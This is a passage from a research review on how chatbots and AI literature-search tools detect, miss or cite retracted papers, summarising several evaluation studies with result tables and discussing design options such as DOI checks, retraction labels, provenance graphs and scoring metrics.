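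A retraction notice can also appear in one database but not in another. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the user forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes an article that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref in December 2025. About four months later, Zotero still showed no warning. The poster suspects that Zotero checks only the Retraction Watch database, and that retractions publishers report to Crossref do not automatically enter it.

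Other copies of a paper may carry no retraction warning. If a graph holds Hartmann and Park's preprint and article as separate works, it may flag only the article. A PDF saved before the retraction will not mention it. An agent that searches the open web may also find retracted results second-hand. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 Wikipedia pages. Occasionally the original disappears from the publisher's site. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that the Association for Computing Machinery moves some removed articles to a closed archive, so Retraction Watch may hold records that readers can no longer find there.

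### What models remember about retractions

A model without search can identify a retraction only from its training. Thelwall tested three such models on 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 identified 19. The models wrongly classified the remaining 82% to 88% as not retracted.

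The models had learned something. All three identified the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have agreed on fewer than one paper on average. But their explanations were usually wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but according to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing. When models denied a retraction, they often explained that the title and abstract did not mention one.

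Thelwall also ran the test on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight MDPI journals. Given titles and abstracts, the models falsely claimed a retraction in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. This rate is very low, but retractions are also rare. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 papers with 100 retractions, models with these average rates would flag about 15 of the retracted papers and 57 unretracted ones, so only about a fifth of their flags would be correct. The true share could be lower, because the 161 papers were famous and models are less likely to recall ordinary retractions.

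The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full text, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. This suggests that a model can use a warning in the text it is given, even when it has no memory of the retraction.

Models cannot make up for a missing notice by judging the paper themselves. When Thelwall asked them to report only clear errors in methods, Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from each journal. Thelwall checked the claims for 30 articles and found plausible problems in two.

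A model may also fail to mention a retraction because the user did not ask about it. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to score the research quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. About two-thirds had an ordinary retraction notice. The others had corrections, replacements, expressions of concern or criticism on sites such as PubPeer. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 papers received relatively high scores. Some of the notices may have appeared after the model's training data ended in October 2023, but that cannot explain why none were mentioned.

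The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes about two-thirds of the time, including for at least one claim that other research had refuted more than a decade earlier. This share is not an error rate, since a claim can be true even if the paper that made it was unsound.

Chatbots do no better when they check a whole bibliography. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other authors called J. Boldt.

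On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of papers by others with the same name, or roughly ten papers per chatbot in total. This difference suggests that the chatbots judged papers partly by their author. Three months later, some of them answered only that certain papers were worth checking, so the user still has to check them.

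### What search tools do with retracted papers

Tools with access to current records should do better, because they can look up a notice that the model fails to reproduce from its training data. The results depend heavily on the tool.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?" and asked three chatbots to answer them.

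| Chatbot | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers that noted the retraction | Answers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

Naming the retracted paper was the correct answer to these questions, so the failures are the answers without a warning. These made up 28 of ChatGPT's 74 answers and 37 of Grok's 69. DeepSeek's single use of a retracted paper does not show caution, because it invented references for most of these questions and for all 20 comparison questions about sound papers. None of the three models wrongly described a sound paper as retracted.

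Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers in the Retraction Watch database and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. They asked every question twice. A vague answer such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong.

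| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers that appeared in topic searches without a warning (of 15) | Questions where the repeat changed the rating (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
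| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus are made for searching research literature, yet they never answered all five questions correctly. ScienceOS and Consensus did as well as Claude at keeping retracted papers out of a search, as each of the three included an unmarked retracted paper for six topics. Their failure to get all five right must therefore come mainly from the other questions, about the paper itself and its retraction. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools rely on databases that are not regularly synchronised with current sources, though they could not test this.

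A low number in the middle column is also hard to interpret, because a tool counted as correct whenever it did not mention the retracted paper, whether it had rejected the paper, did not have it or ranked others higher. The sample was small, so ChatGPT 5's 8 of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%. Thirteen of the 15 papers were medical, and the test did not cover paid versions.

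Better retraction data probably helps AI literature tools avoid citing retracted papers. The AI Incident Database reproduces a 2025 MIT Technology Review report on a test of four tools with 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then began to use retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the test was repeated in August, it cited five, down from 18, though other changes to the tool may have contributed.

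### A famous retraction and a quiet one

Publicity may affect whether a tool detects a retraction. In June 2025, Tay asked several tools about a 2020 paper on mentorship in science whose retraction had been widely discussed. The follow-up, Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, used another 2020 paper, whose 2021 retraction had drawn one Retraction Watch post and one brief PubPeer comment.

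| Tool | Famous retraction | Quiet retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Warned | Warned |
| Undermind | No warning | Warned |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Warned | No warning |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |
| Elicit | Warned | Did not find the paper |
| SciSpace | No warning | Found it only after Tay filtered by year and journal |
| scite assistant | No warning | Used it only when Tay restricted it to a set containing the paper |
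| Scopus AI | Left the paper out | Not reported |

The differences seem to depend on where each tool could find the warning. OpenAI's and Gemini's agents search the open web and found the Retraction Watch post. Undermind warned only when the title in its metadata included the word "RETRACTED". Tay thinks Ai2 ScholarQA may have relied on what later papers said about the famous paper, and no later papers discussed the quiet one. Tay also suspects that SciSpace and scite rank flagged papers lower, and that the famous paper's 40 or more citations outweighed the penalty. The trials used one paper of each kind, so they can't show how common these weaknesses are.

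Tay uploaded a PDF of the retracted paper to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's NotebookLM, Elicit, SciSpace and scite. All six summarised it without a warning, even when "RETRACTED" was stamped across its pages. The models Thelwall tested usually recognised a retraction marked in the title, but Thelwall had asked them directly whether the journal had retracted the paper.

### Removing, flagging or ignoring a retracted paper

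If an agent ignores a retraction notice, a reviewer may base a conclusion on the retracted paper, so this is clearly the worst option. It is harder to decide whether the agent should remove the paper or show it with a warning.

Removing a retracted paper keeps its claims out of the agent's notes, where a warning could easily get lost. Tay recommends removal by default, with an optional mode that shows retracted papers and marks them. Labenbacher and colleagues consider either removal or a clear warning suitable for research tools, but they prefer a warning in general-purpose chatbots because some users study retracted papers for historical or methodological reasons.

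Silent removal causes problems, however. If an agent drops Hartmann and Park's article without comment, a hospital manager who has already read it cannot tell whether the agent rejected it or failed to find it, and may add it back. The manager also has no reason to look for other papers that depend on it. Silent removal also hides errors in the retraction data. While OpenAlex was mislabelling 2,300 works, a tool that filtered on its retraction flag would have silently dropped them.

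The reason for a retraction also matters, because a paper retracted as a duplicate may have a sound original that the reviewer should cite instead. Duplicate publication was given as a reason in 10% of the retraction notices that Gracia examined.

It is therefore probably best to exclude retracted papers from a literature review's evidence and list them separately, with the date and reason for each retraction. Ordinary code should check every DOI against the Retraction Watch data when the agent retrieves papers and again when it has finished writing. The second check would also catch references the model supplied from memory. For uploaded files, Tay suggests extracting the DOI from the PDF and looking it up the same way. None of these tests measured whether reviewers reach better conclusions with one design than with another.

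Even a perfect check would miss many unreliable papers, since journals have retracted only a minority of suspected paper-mill articles.

### Labels, shared formats and identifiers

Integrity labels on database records are the best supported of the other measures. Databases already use them, and Gracia measured how completely OpenAlex applies its retraction flag. Consensus's improvement and Undermind's reliance on titles both suggest that tools can use such labels. Libraries are adding them too. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from MSK Library at a New York cancer centre, reports that LibKey products, which link readers to articles, now include retraction alerts.

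Labels do not stop authors from citing retracted work. In Gracia's sample, 53% of the retracted papers were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction, though some of those works may discuss the retraction. Labels for anything short of retraction are less dependable because databases cover expressions of concern poorly. No test in this group measured whether AI tools pass on an expression of concern.

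Shared formats for retraction data are in use, but nobody appears to have measured their effect on AI tools. Crossref offers the combined data through its data service and as a downloadable file, so developers no longer have to collect notices from each publisher. Retraction Watch still sorts notices into retractions, corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements, which differ from Crossref's own update types. It also uses 111 codes for the reasons, which *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* had to merge into broader categories to compare publishers. OpenAlex mislabelled works because its software combined several kinds of notice in a single field.

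Tracing retractions through author and institution identifiers is still at the prototype stage. A Retraction Watch entry identifies the paper by DOI where one exists, but it lists authors and affiliations as text. Finding a researcher's other papers therefore requires matching names, which often treats different people as one or one person as several. At *CrossRef Metadata Sprint 2025*, a two-day event in Madrid, developers connected the data to ROR, a public register of identifiers for research institutions, aiming to count retractions by institution, publisher or country. They describe the result as a prototype.

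Better identifiers would help an investigator find papers worth rechecking. They would be a poor basis for an automatic filter, because an author with one retraction may have many sound papers. The chatbots in Metze's experiment already made the mistake of treating Boldt's sound papers as suspect. An identifier also doesn't show that the work attached to it is reliable.

### Audit trails for individual claims

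A retraction notice applies to a whole paper, but a reader usually needs to know what supports one sentence. Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents store their reasoning as a graph. Its nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims, and its edges record whether one node supports, contradicts or refines another. A reader could follow the edges from a claim back to an excerpt from each source.

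They define four measures for such a graph:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

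In their example, an agent uses four sources to make three claims about whether giving a language model retrieved documents makes its long answers more accurate. Without recorded reasoning, only one claim has a valid path (coverage 0.33), one of the four citations supports its claim (soundness 0.25), and the report mentions none of the conflicts (transparency 0). With recorded reasoning, all three scores are 1. The example illustrates the definitions and does not show that real agents would improve this much.

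The measures would also be difficult to calculate. Contradiction transparency requires someone to know every conflict among the sources, including those the agent missed. Soundness depends on software that judges whether sources support claims, and such programs often disagree. Rasheed and colleagues argue that graphs do not cost too much, because automated checks take milliseconds per claim, while checking a finished report by hand can cost more than producing it. They do not report a trial with reviewers.

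None of the four measures accounts for retraction. Suppose an agent accurately cites Hartmann and Park's retracted article, and no other source conflicts with it. The claim has a complete path, the citation supports it, and an expert can confirm this quickly, so the report would score perfectly. Rasheed and colleagues want the graph to record each source's reliability, but they do not include it in a score. A stored DOI would at least let software recheck the sources later and find every claim that depends on a newly retracted paper.

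Abaskohi and colleagues built a control layer that also stores sources and claims as a graph. They tested it with evidence they planted at the start of an agent's work, but did not measure how easily people can audit a report.

### Disclosing the corpus and scoring the agent

Chauhan, whose amplification index multiplies assumed biases, also makes two proposals that nobody appears to have tested. The first would have conferences and journals require a "training corpus card" with any paper that an AI research system helped produce. The card would list the system's sources, the date of its newest literature, whether its developers removed or flagged retracted papers, and whether its own reports can be added to its corpus. It would also give the share of the corpus's empirical claims that report negative, null or failed results, which is 8% for Chauhan's imaginary chemistry system.

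Such a card would tell reviewers about limits that they cannot see in the finished paper, but outsiders can rarely verify it. Gracia could look for retracted papers in peS2o only because the corpus's developers had published it. A "yes" for retraction filtering would also be of little use without the date of the retraction data, since journals may retract a paper after the developers have collected it.

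Chauhan's other proposal is a score that penalises agents for relying on retracted papers:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

If Hartmann and Park's article is the only retracted paper among an agent's 40 supporting citations, and the agent gives no warning, the score is 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. Software could calculate most of this from Crossref and Retraction Watch data, but someone must still judge whether a citation is used as support or only discusses the retraction.

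Chauhan expects an agent that cites broadly from the literature to score about 0.998 even if it ignores retractions, because retracted papers are rare. The score is useful only for subjects where retractions are common. It also treats all citations alike, so a report whose main conclusion rests on the retracted article still gets 0.975. A report with no citations gets 1, because the formula sets the denominator to 1. Silently removing a retracted paper gets the same score as giving a clear explanation.

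The tests by Labenbacher and colleagues and by MIT Technology Review suggest a more demanding measure. Researchers could ask questions to which a retracted paper is an obvious answer and count how often the agent relies on that paper without a warning. They would also need similar questions about sound papers, so that an agent could not score well simply by leaving papers out.
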